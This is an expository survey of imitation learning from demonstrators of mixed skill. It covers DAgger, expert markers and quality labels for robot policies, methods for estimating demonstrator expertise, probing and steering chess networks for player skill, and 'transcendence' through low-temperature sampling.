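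DAgger's guarantee depends on whether mistakes can be undone. It limits the imitator's extra loss to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the imitator itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. u is a small constant if an expert can recover within a few steps, but it grows with T if one mistake ruins the rest of the attempt, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

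Robotics researchers still use the idea. The method in *RePO-VLA* (2026) forces a robot into slips and displacements and collects corrections from there. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, starts from a policy trained with a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong.

### An expert takes over from a novice

DAgger keeps the expert's answers and throws away the novice's actions. Many existing records contain both, such as a forum thread in which a programmer corrects a beginner's code. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) built a small, controlled version of such data in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*.

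The agents cross a 20 by 20 grid to reach a goal worth 100 points. Each step onto an ordinary cell loses 1 point, and each step onto a high-penalty cell loses 20. The high-penalty cells form one to four rectangles, each three to six cells on a side. The expert takes the best route. The novice has the same goal and plans just as well, but ignores the extra penalty of those cells. Once the novice has spent two consecutive actions in high-penalty cells, the expert takes over and finishes the route. The novice's errors therefore come from ignorance and follow a pattern, unlike those of a random agent.

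For each of ten grids, Yu and colleagues trained one network on 100,000 expert routes and another on 100,000 routes begun by the novice. No route in either set started or ended in a costly cell. They then tested the networks on 320 new pairs of start and goal for each of three kinds of trial.

| Trial | Trained on experts alone | Trained on novices corrected by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe: the novice's route happens to avoid costly cells | Generally succeeds | Generally succeeds |
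| Hazardous: the novice's route crosses costly cells | Generally avoids them | Reaches the goal, but doesn't avoid them |
| Recovery: the route starts in a costly cell | Fails to produce a valid route | Often valid, sometimes optimal |

The network's failure on hazardous trials is what we should expect from accurate prediction. Every route in the mixed collection begins with the novice, so the best guess about the next step is a novice's step. The network learned to walk into the penalized cells and then leave them.

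The recovery result is a more extreme case of the coverage problem in Manhattan. The networks received each cell as a separate symbol, and experts almost never enter costly cells. A network trained only on experts had therefore learned almost nothing about which cells border its starting cell, and could hardly have planned a way out even if its training had taught it to leave.

### What the markers add

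Yu and colleagues then marked the start of every route with one symbol for "expert" or another for "novice", and inserted the expert symbol wherever an expert took over. The symbols only distinguished the two types of agent. They also varied the share of routes that an expert had walked from start to finish, and tested the networks on hazardous trials.

When full expert routes made up 0.5% of the data (500 out of 100,000), networks trained with markers and given the expert marker found the optimal path about 30% of the time. Networks trained without markers almost never did, and their success rose only in proportion to the share of expert routes.

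Five hundred routes could have such a large effect because the expert marker also appeared at every takeover. The training data therefore contained many stretches of expert behaviour, though most began in the middle of a costly area, so the network had to generalise from leaving such areas to avoiding them. A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the corrected routes with routes that novices walked to the end, networks did worse if full expert routes made up 5% or less of the data. Above 5%, the two kinds of data were equally useful. Corrected routes are about 6% longer, but the advantage remained when the researchers matched the total amount of data.

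Networks trained on fully marked data failed completely without the expert marker at test time, because every route in that data began with a marker. Yu and colleagues fixed this by hiding each marker at random during training. The networks then worked without a marker, and when given one, they still outperformed networks trained on unmarked data.

Hiding some markers protects a system from breaking down when the marker is missing, but users still have to include an expert marker to get expert behaviour. Without a marker, success was again only proportional to the share of expert routes, so a network trained on 0.5% expert routes would still almost always behave like a novice.

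### When nobody recorded who was skilled

Many datasets identify the demonstrators without rating them. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each one's expertise and the best policy together. Their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator i chooses action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s, i) = ρ × B(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / n

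B is the best policy, which the method has to learn, and n is the number of possible actions. The expertise ρ runs from 0 (random choice) to 1 (the best policy). In the earlier example with two moves, if the best policy always picks the better move, the expert who picks it 90% of the time has a ρ of 0.8, and the novice has a ρ of 0.

Expertise can vary by situation, because someone may wash dishes well and vacuum badly:

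ρ = σ(f(s) · wᵢ)

Here f(s) is a list of numbers representing the skills the situation calls for, and wᵢ lists how good demonstrator i is at each. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts B, f and w together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Demonstrators whose actions look random get a low ρ, so their actions have less influence on B.

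ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, against 0.18 for plain imitation, in a simulated room with moving obstacles where one of the ten demonstrators was competent and the rest acted almost at random. Finding the competent demonstrator doesn't explain the whole gap, since ILEED also outscored plain imitation, 0.94 to 0.63, when all ten were equally competent.

Tests with human demonstrators showed smaller gains. Six people, grouped into "worse", "okay" and "better" pairs, operated a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of these groups, the average success rate was 66.4% for ILEED and 61.6% for the strongest ordinary imitation method. When trained on all six people's demonstrations, both methods reached 78.0%. In chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players in order of rating, but its skill estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933, and those for the top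 two groups differed by 0.0001.

ILEED's most distinctive result comes from demonstrators with different strengths. Beliaev and colleagues simulated three demonstrators, each expert at one of three tasks and nearly random at the other two. ILEED scored 0.70 across the tasks, while the best single demonstrator scored 0.44. But when the demonstrators acted well at least half the time on their weak tasks, the best of them slightly outscored ILEED.

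The assumption that errors are random is the most likely to fail. Suppose nine beginners and one master reach the chess position from the start of this report, and all nine beginners play the knight to f6. Random errors would have been spread over 28 moves, so the beginners' agreement looks like skill. With data from that position alone, the fitted policy favors the knight move and gets mated.

Random errors can also be hard to distinguish from a mixed policy. A player who chooses one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time may be following a policy that always chooses the first move but making errors, or correctly following a policy that mixes the two. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can separate these cases if it knows the correct f and the skills needed in different situations overlap in the right way, but in practice it has to learn f from the same data.

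Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow errors to have a pattern. They treat each demonstrator's data as a mix of the same two ways of behaving, one good and one bad, in proportions that vary between demonstrators. A classifier learns to guess who produced each action, and the method uses the differences between demonstrators to separate the two ways of behaving. In simulated control tasks, it did about as well as methods trained only on the good actions, even when good actions made up 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data.

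However, the method needs at least one expert judgement to establish which of the two is good. Patterns of agreement can sort demonstrators into groups, but identifying the right group takes outside information or an assumption, such as that errors are random. Pan and colleagues also assume that beginners all go wrong in the same way, but real beginners may go wrong in several.

### Robots that take quality as an input

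Some robotics developers now label how well each action or attempt went, regardless of who performed it. The company Physical Intelligence builds vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained one of these models on human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who took control of the robot.

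A second network predicts from each situation how many steps remain until the task succeeds. An action's *advantage* is how much better things go afterwards than that network predicted. Amin and colleagues tag each action in the training data "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The robot is given the positive tag when it performs a task. A skilled operator's mistake can be tagged negative, and a clumsy robot's lucky grasp can be tagged positive. Every human correction is tagged positive. During training, the tag is left out at random, much as Yu and colleagues hid their markers.

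On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. These figures compare the model with itself before it had practised on the robot, so the gain combines the effects of the tags and the new experience. A fairer test of the tags compared the tagged model with one trained on the same data to copy high-advantage actions more strongly. The second model folded T-shirts reasonably reliably, but much more slowly. The researchers also found limits to DAgger-style correction. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, even experts intervene inconsistently, and corrections don't teach subtler qualities such as speed.

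The company's next model uses more detailed labels. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) labels each attempt with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marks the segments that contain mistakes. All the labels are missing from 15% of training examples, and each one is missing from a further 5%. In use, the robot is asked for quality 5, no mistakes and a length near the fast end of the recorded range. The company's shorter account, also titled *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), explains that poor attempts by earlier robots would normally risk teaching bad habits, but become usable once labels identify them as slow or low in quality.

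Ai and colleagues tested this by training eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their human demonstrations, each with and without labels. As they added worse demonstrations, performance kept improving with labels but could fall without them. This is the most direct evidence that labels let a model benefit from weaker demonstrators, although it covers one task and comes from the company that built the system.

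In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) found much less consistent gains. They trained three robot models on the same 5,000 simulated demonstrations by volunteers and other online contributors, fine-tuned them for 24 tasks and ran 1,200 trials of each version. A program scored each demonstration by how steadily it progressed towards the goal. Below, the success rates with labels are calculated from the relative gains the paper reports.

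| Model | Plain imitation | With quality labels | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 1.02% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 73.77% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 8.09% |

The model with the largest relative gain still fails more than 90% of the time. With 1,200 trials, a success rate near 57% has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the gain for π0.5 could easily be chance, and the gain for X-VLA is doubtful. X-VLA also did better when the researchers simply discarded the worse half of the data. The labels may matter more at Physical Intelligence because its data, which include failures and many attempts by the robots themselves, vary more in quality than these demonstrations.

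Quality labels can also describe several attributes separately. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026), users can specify how fast and how smoothly a robot should act. After each round, the researchers label the robot's successful attempts with their measured speed and smoothness, then retrain the policy on them. Some later attempts were better than the original demonstrations.

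### Filter, label, estimate or leave mixed

Leaving the data mixed is right when the aim is to predict the whole population, and it can also be the best simple choice for performance. In the nut-and-rod task, ordinary imitation succeeded 78% of the time with all six operators' demonstrations and 66% with only the two better operators'. The full set was three times as large, so the result doesn't show that weak demonstrations are better than strong ones, but discarding the weak ones did lower performance. Mixing becomes riskier as the share of very bad data grows. *AWLS* (2026) added noise to expert robot demonstrations until their success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 20%, then mixed them with clean ones. Plain imitation reproduced both kinds, and every method got worse as the noisy share grew. If a model performs a task well on one attempt and clumsily on the next from the same start,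 it has probably learned both the skilled and the clumsy behavior.

Filtering makes sense when the worst part of the data adds few useful situations. It needs a good measure of quality, and how skilled a demonstration looks is an unreliable one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that the demonstrations people rate highest don't always improve a policy the most. Selecting demonstrations by their estimated effect on the policy's success raised its success rate by 38%. Training on a random selection of the same size is a useful check, because in Yan and colleagues' tests, one quality measure produced an X-VLA model three percentage points worse than random selection did. Filters can also remove the recoveries that make a policy robust, so the interruption test from the previous section is worth repeating after filtering.

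When the data include failures or corrections that someone can judge, labelling them keeps coverage that filtering would lose. Chess models that take a rating as input use the same approach. Labels should go on the smallest unit that people or programs can judge reliably, because a single label for the whole person hides a novice's good moves and an expert's slips. Some training examples should have no label, and the finished model should be tested with the best label, the worst label and no label. If its behaviour barely changes, the model is not using the label. A label such as speed can also reflect an easy starting position, so asking for "fast" may teach the robot little about skill. The advantage tag reduces this problem by comparing each action with what was likely from that situation.

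When developers know only who produced each demonstration, they can fall back on estimating each demonstrator's expertise. This works best when demonstrators differ, have complementary strengths and make unrelated errors. The same conditions help majority voting among noisy experts. Before relying on the estimates, a developer should find situations where the demonstrators repeatedly split into the same groups, and ask an expert to judge a few of those situations. If the expert agrees with the demonstrators the method rated lowest, the method has probably treated a common error as skill.

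## Testing whether a model tracks the skill of the agent it predicts

ILEED uses equations designed to estimate expertise. A network trained only to predict behaviour may also learn to estimate it, since under the type-mixture formula, knowing which type of agent is acting improves predictions. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) studied a very simple case, training an observer network to predict what an agent would do in a new small grid world after seeing it act a few times in others.

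In their first experiment, the agents could move in four directions or stay put, and they ignored their surroundings. Each agent had its own fixed probabilities for the five actions. The researchers created several populations of agents. In the most predictable population, almost every agent had one favourite action that it took nearly every time, while agents in the most random population spread their choices more evenly. Each observer trained on 1,000 agents from one population and saw up to ten past actions by each agent.

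An ideal observer would give each action the probability

P(action) = (k + α) / (n + 5α)

Here n is the number of past actions seen, k is how many of them were the action in question, and α describes how random the population's agents are, from 0.01 for the most predictable to 3 for the most random. Before seeing any actions, an ideal observer of either population gives each action a 20% probability. After seeing an agent move left once, it should give "left" 96% for the predictable population and 25% for the random one. After five moves left in a row, the probabilities are 99% and 40%. The trained observers came close to these ideal predictions, so they made different predictions from the same behaviour depending on which population they had trained on. They also predicted new agents from their own population better than agents from another.

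An observer trained on both extremes learned to expect two kinds of agent and to infer which kind it was watching. By the formula, if the two kinds are equally common, an agent whose first two actions differ is about 95% likely to be the random kind. The first action alone doesn't help identify the kind, because both kinds are equally likely to start with any of the five actions.

In a later experiment, the agents were neural networks with different abilities. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some could both see and remember. The observer never received these labels, but after a few episodes it predicted, for example, that a blind agent would keep going until it hit a wall. It also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. One group followed walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise, a difference in habit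 that doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in skill.

### The order of the test

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave their observer a separate component for summarising the agent, so they knew where to look for information about the agent. Most networks have no such component. A developer can find out whether one of these networks estimates skill in five steps.

1. Find trajectories with a trustworthy measure of skill, such as a rating, and keep that measure out of the model's input.
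2. Train a probe to predict the measure from the model's internal activity, and test it on trajectories that the probe hasn't seen.
3. Train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random, untrained weights. If it does as well, the first probe's accuracy says nothing about what the network learned.
4. Steer the network by pushing its activity in the direction that the probe associates with higher or lower skill.
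5. Measure the resulting behaviour in situations that are otherwise identical, including whether the errors resemble those of real agents at that level.

### A skill estimate in a network that never saw a rating

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* follows these steps most fully. Karvonen's two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, learned chess by predicting the next character in written records of Lichess games, which included the moves but not the players' ratings.

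Karvonen's first probe estimated White's rating from the network's activity between turns 25 and 35. It was wrong by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so even a poor probe could get fairly close by guessing near the middle. Karvonen therefore had the probe classify players as below 1550 or above 2050 instead. The probe was correct 90.5% of the time on the trained 16-layer network and 69.3% on the untrained one. For the 8-layer network, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%.

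A probe can read some information about skill from an untrained network because random weights scramble the text without erasing it, and the text of strong and weak players' games differs, perhaps in the choice of openings. The drop in errors from 30.7% to 9.5% is the evidence that the network learned to estimate skill. Probes on the untrained networks became more accurate in deeper layers, and Karvonen had no explanation for this.

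To steer the networks, Karvonen averaged their activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average. This difference is a *skill vector*, which can be added to or subtracted from the network's activity at every character. The steered networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the lowest level of Stockfish, rated roughly 1300. Some games started from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates, with a draw counting as half a win.

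| Network and start | No steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The right-hand column is the least informative, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. Karvonen did rule out crude damage, by requiring that over 98% of the steered networks' moves stay legal. Making a network stronger by accident is much harder. But the gains from the normal starting position were small, and Karvonen reported the best of several steering settings, which makes small gains look larger. The gains may have been small because the average player in the training games was rated 1690, already stronger than the network, and steering it towards stronger players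 can't add ability it doesn't have.

The large gain came after random openings, and it has two possible explanations. The network may have inferred from the random moves that the players were weak, and so predicted weak moves. Or the positions may have been unlike anything in its training data, so that it played them badly without inferring anything about the players. Random moves should favour each side about equally often, which would pull the win rate towards 50%, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the fall to 16.7%.

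Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill, which supports the first explanation. The skill vector's effect also supports it, because the vector improved play a lot in these games but only a little from the normal starting position. If the network had just been unable to handle random openings, it is hard to see why a vector calculated from ordinary games would restore half of the lost performance.

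But the probe was trained on ordinary games and had only two labels to choose from, so "weak" may just have been the closer of two poor matches for the random games. The skill vector may also reflect more than skill. Weak players probably reach messier positions than strong players do, in which case the vector also contains the difference between messy and orderly boards. Adding it could then help the network handle a strange position regardless of what it had inferred about the players. The inference of weak players probably accounts for a good part of the loss, since adding the vector more than doubled the win rate, but these experiments don't show how large a part.

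A cleaner experiment would have the network play from the same position after two different move sequences, one of sensible moves and the other of typical beginners' mistakes that happen to cancel out. Both kinds of sequence would be familiar to the network, so if it played worse after the mistakes, unfamiliarity could not be the reason.

### From weakened engines to Maia-3

Karvonen measured how often the steered networks won, which leaves out part of the fifth step. A network can become as weak as a beginner without making a beginner's mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran into this problem with conventional chess programs before they built Maia.

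The usual way to weaken a chess program is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. Fifteen versions of Stockfish weakened this way matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor even of fairly weak players, although it plays far better than they do. Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, was tested at various stages of its training. The best version matched 46% of moves, but each version was about equally accurate for players of all ratings. Neither limiting Stockfish's search nor using earlier versions of Leela produced the mistakes a weaker person would make.

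The Maia chess networks, which were trained on human games, tracked the skill of the players they predicted. Each network learned from 12 million games in one rating band, and its accuracy at predicting moves peaked for players near that band, usually in the band just above. Peak accuracy ranged from 50.8% to 52.9%. Adding the kind of look-ahead search that chess engines use lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while including each side's previous six moves in the input raised it by about three percentage points.

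Maia uses a separate network for each of nine rating levels. Nothing ties the networks' predictions together, so they give an erratic picture of how people improve. A player might appear to find the right move at one level, blunder at the next and find it again at the one after. Tang and colleagues counted the positions in which the predicted probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating. This happened in about 1% of positions with Maia and 27% with Maia-2, a single network that takes the ratings as inputs. Tang and colleagues also varied the two players' ratings separately. Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's prediction in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%.

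Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced Maia-3, which treats each of the 64 squares as a token and sees the current position along with the seven before it. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, but Maia-3 represents a rating k as a point on the line between two learned vectors:

e(k) = (1 − k/5000) × e(weak) + (k/5000) × e(strong)

On 884,049 positions from fast online games, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves. Maia-2 predicted 52.0%, and the original Maia predicted 51.6% when the researchers used the network closest to each player's rating. No model could come near 100%, because the same player will not always make the same move in the same position. Only part of the five-point gain over Maia-2 can come from a better model of skill. Maia-2 doesn't see earlier positions, and seeing them made a substantial difference in Monroe and colleagues' tests. It was also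 trained on slower games than the test games.

The formula accepts any rating up to 5000, but the model has few human games to learn from near the top of that range. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) added a chess engine's analysis to Maia-3's predictions to see where it would help. The average prediction penalty fell by about half a percent for players rated 2500 to 2800, but by 4% between 2800 and 2900 and by 22% above 3000. Carlson concludes that the rating input is no longer well grounded at the highest ratings, where players' own calculation matters more. A developer who asks such a model to play at a level near the limit of its training data should check the results against real players at that level.

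Bad moves can also come from time pressure rather than low skill. The training data for the Maia models excludes moves that people made with under 30 seconds left. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) kept those moves and trained two nearly identical networks, only one of which received clock information. Human moves were on average 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than the best move when players had ample time, and 136 centipawns worse when they had less than 5% of their time left. When time was that short, the network without clock information played 14.9 centipawns better than the human average, while the other stayed within 1.4 centipawns of it.

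Dziwniel and Lu's follow-up test is a good template for the fifth step. They took positions in which the human player was short of time and changed only the network's inputs for the clock and the pace of recent moves. People blundered in 11.6% of these positions, and the clock-aware network blundered in 11.4%. When it was given comfortable times for the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. Because only the time inputs changed, the difference can't come from the positions. A larger version of their network also slightly outscored Maia-3 under Maia-3's own test conditions, 57.88% to 57.46%.

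### Does a low rating remove knowledge?

When Maia-2 receives a low rating and predicts a blunder, its internal activity may no longer represent the threat that the player is about to overlook, or it may still represent the threat even though the model predicts the blunder. The difference matters to anyone who infers a model's abilities from its performance or uses a model as a simulated student.

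Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, tested this on more than a million positions. In each, Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and plays the best move from some higher setting upward. The researchers defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Most are about whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and others cover forks, pins and king safety. For each concept and each of the 11 rating settings, they trained probes on Maia-2's activity.

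The probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every skill setting. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. So Maia-2's weak play at low settings isn't caused by losing track of which pieces are under attack.

Earlier probes of Maia-2 by Tang and colleagues limit this conclusion. The probes recovered simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, equally well at every rating. They recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position less well at low ratings, where they could even do worse after the layers that take in the rating than before them. A low rating may therefore degrade the model's representation of who is winning but not of simple facts about the board. The 172 concepts do not include an evaluation of who is winning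 or anything that requires looking several moves ahead.

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether they could recover good moves from the network's internal activity at low rating settings. They froze all of Maia-2 except its output layer, which turns the final internal activity into scores for moves and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They then retrained a separate copy of this layer for each of 71 concepts to choose the best move at every rating setting. The figures below are the shares of new positions in which the network chose the best move.

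| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The middle column shows the results of steering, in which the researchers used a second network to break Maia-2's activity into thousands of features and then amplified those associated with the relevant concept. Amplifying random features instead raised accuracy in the lowest band to only 16.3%, so the choice of features mattered.

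To test whether the retrained output layer had learned good moves from scratch during its extra training at low settings, Jiao and colleagues retrained it using only activity from the highest setting. It still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. The output layer can only reweight what reaches it, so the information needed for the better move was already present at low settings, in much the same form as at high ones.

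However, the jump from 14.4% to 82.8% is easy to overinterpret because it partly reflects how the researchers selected positions. They kept only positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting, which makes the starting figure low, and finds the best move at its highest. The result therefore doesn't cover mistakes that Maia-2 makes at every rating.

The retrained layers also had an easier task than a real player, who has to notice which of many features matters. The selection of positions partly settled this in advance, because a position counted towards a concept only if the best move dealt with that concept and the low-rated prediction ignored it. A layer for threats to the piece on e4 was therefore trained only on positions where responding to that threat was correct, and the researchers chose the test positions in the same way. When they applied each layer to the other concepts'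 positions, it did worse on average than the original layer at every setting from 1200 up. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the layers didn't just learn to play better chess in general. It also means that nobody has found a single adjustment that makes the low-rated Maia-2 a strong player.

The experiment also doesn't locate the cause of weak play. Maia-2's original output layer receives no rating and is the same for every setting, so the rating can change the predicted move only by changing the activity that reaches that layer. Retraining the layer shows that a different readout can still extract the good move despite this change. It doesn't show how the earlier layers normally turn a low rating into a blunder, and Jiao and colleagues say that their results don't rule out other mechanisms.

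### Computation moves deeper as the rating rises

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked inside those earlier layers, though in Maia-3. The version studied has eight layers with 16 attention heads each, and an attention head is a component that passes information between squares. Litman switched off the 128 heads one at a time, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and recorded how much the network's score for a particular move changed. The average depth of the computation behind that move is then

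depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

where both sums run over all the heads.

Litman first tested forks that attack the king and queen at once and so win the queen. He used positions in which Maia-3 chose the fork at every rating, so that he was not simply comparing found forks with missed ones. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces, and at least half of the increase came between 700 and 1200.

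In the same positions, moves that hang a piece became less likely as the rating rose, but their average depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. This suggests that depth does not just follow the network's confidence in a move, which generally rises with rating for good moves. A second measure that involves no switching off gave a similar result, with the fork's score reaching three quarters of its final value later in the network at higher ratings.

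Results for individual heads suggest how this happens. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two later heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at high ratings as at low ones, and by a rating of 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head supplies a basic ingredient, such as which valuable pieces could be forked, and that a higher rating adds more specialised computation. This fits Jiao and colleagues' finding that basic facts remain at low settings, but the two studies used different networks, and nobody has run both tests on the same one.

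Litman compares the result with evidence that human experts plan further ahead than novices. The comparison is loose, because a layer of a network is not equivalent to a move of lookahead. In Litman's own tests on chess puzzles, the shift was no larger for solutions that force checkmate in three moves than for those that give it in one. The shift is also less than one layer out of eight, and it appears even for quiet moves that threaten nothing. Still, the result shows that studying a network at one skill setting can give a misleading account of which parts matter at another.

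### Ways that probe results mislead

Most of these problems can make a network look better at estimating skill than it is, and a few can hide an estimate that the network does make.

1. The probe may have an easy question. Telling players below 1550 from players above 2050 leaves out the range in which most Lichess games fall. A developer who needs to separate 1700 from 1900 should test exactly that.

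2. The label may stand for something other than human skill. Carlson checked the accounts behind high-rated Lichess games and found that declared computer programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules produced 59% to 77% of the unfiltered data between 2900 and 3000. Above 3000 they produced at least 76%. A probe trained on those labels would mostly learn to recognise machines. Among ordinary club players the data were almost clean.

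3. The probe may recognise individuals. Monroe and colleagues point to earlier work that reliably identified chess players from just a few of their games. If the same people appear in the probe's training and test data, it can score well by remembering who they are, so the split should be by player.

4. An untrained network is a necessary control but a lenient one. The probe on the trained network should also beat a classifier that sees only the visible record, such as the opening and the number of captures. This is the chess counterpart of Kwon's word-counting control.

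5. A probe gives an answer even when the right answer is "neither". Adding games with random openings to the probe's training data as a third class would show whether a network distinguishes strange play from weak play.

6. An average can hide a loss. Of the 172 concepts in *Playing Dumb*, 128 concern attackers and defenders on single squares. If a low rating mainly affects planning, a score averaged over such concepts will barely move. The probes should cover whatever the weaker agents are bad at.

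7. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. Simple linear probes could not read the board in Othello-GPT when they had to sort discs into black and white, but they could when Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours". Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise could find no pattern in their observer's summaries of the neural-network agents. Clear groups appeared only after they changed the training to limit how much information a summary could hold.

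8. Steering can work for the wrong reason. A vector calculated from two groups of games contains every average difference between them, including game length and the pieces left on the board. Matching the two groups on such features helps, as does comparing the vector with random ones of the same size. The steering strength should be chosen on one set of games and the result reported on another.

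## Getting better decisions than the demonstrators made

Adding a skill vector or an expert label can bring a model closer to the best demonstrators in its data. Sometimes a model outperforms all of them, although it has only learned to predict what they do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this effect its name and a definition. Let R(f) be the average reward that a policy f earns over the situations in a test. A model trained on demonstrators with policies f₁ to fₖ shows *transcendence* if

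R(model) > max(R(f₁), …, R(fₖ))

The model therefore has to beat the best demonstrator, and beating the average one isn't enough.

### Why ordinary sampling can't do it

Suppose each demonstrator is equally likely to be the one acting in any given situation. By the mixture formula, a perfectly trained model then gives each action the plain average of the demonstrators' probabilities. If the model draws its actions at random from those probabilities, its average reward is

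R(model) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k

Sampling from a perfect imitator is like asking a randomly chosen demonstrator to make each decision. The model's average performance is therefore the average of the demonstrators' performance, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's.

The way round this is to change how the model's probabilities become actions. *Temperature* is a setting, written τ, that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling:

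P_τ(a) = P(a)^(1/τ) / Σ over a′ of P(a′)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Near zero, the model nearly always takes its most probable action.

If players find the best move 40% of the time and spread the other 60% evenly over three different errors, a model that imitates them will also find the best move 40% of the time under ordinary sampling. But each error has a probability of only 20%, so the best move is the most probable one, and at near-zero temperature the model plays it every time. If the players still find the best move 40% of the time but choose the same blunder 50% of the time and two other errors 5% each, the blunder becomes the most probable move, and at near-zero temperature the model always plays it.

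| Temperature | Best move found, errors spread evenly | Best move found, half of all choices the same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 10% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% |

Sampling from a model at low temperature works like taking a vote among the demonstrators. Each demonstrator divides one vote among the possible actions, the model's probabilities correspond to the totals, and near-zero temperature picks the action with the most votes. That action doesn't need a majority, although Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote. They prove that if always choosing the winning action gives a higher average reward than the best demonstrator gets, then so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold.

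The votes can also come from one person on different occasions. A demonstrator who knows the best action but sometimes acts at random still chooses it most often, so a model that picks the most common action outperforms the demonstrator. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, halving the model's sampling temperature has the same effect as doubling β, the demonstrator's rationality parameter.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that transcendence is possible when each demonstrator is perfect in one area and random in all the others. Very little knowledge is enough. If one player in a hundred knows the best of 28 legal moves and the other 99 choose at random, the best move gets about 4.5% of the votes and every other move about 3.5%. But if two of those 99 always choose the same wrong move, that move gets the most votes, about 5.5%.

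### Chess models trained on weak players

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion Lichess games played in 2023. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters, ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, each on games by players rated no higher than the number in its name. The networks were given the moves and results as text, without ratings or a picture of the board. Each then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts.

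At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their demonstrators only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 didn't exceed its demonstrators at any temperature. The ratings are indirect, because the researchers rated Stockfish by having it play Maia networks on Lichess. But that calibration would have to be wrong by several hundred points to explain ChessFormer 1000's result.

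Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. In 100 games by ChessFormer 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about 2.2 percentage points per move on average and by more than five in some positions. We should expect this pattern if the vote removes occasional serious blunders. The network still matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time at the low temperature, compared with 23% at the high one.

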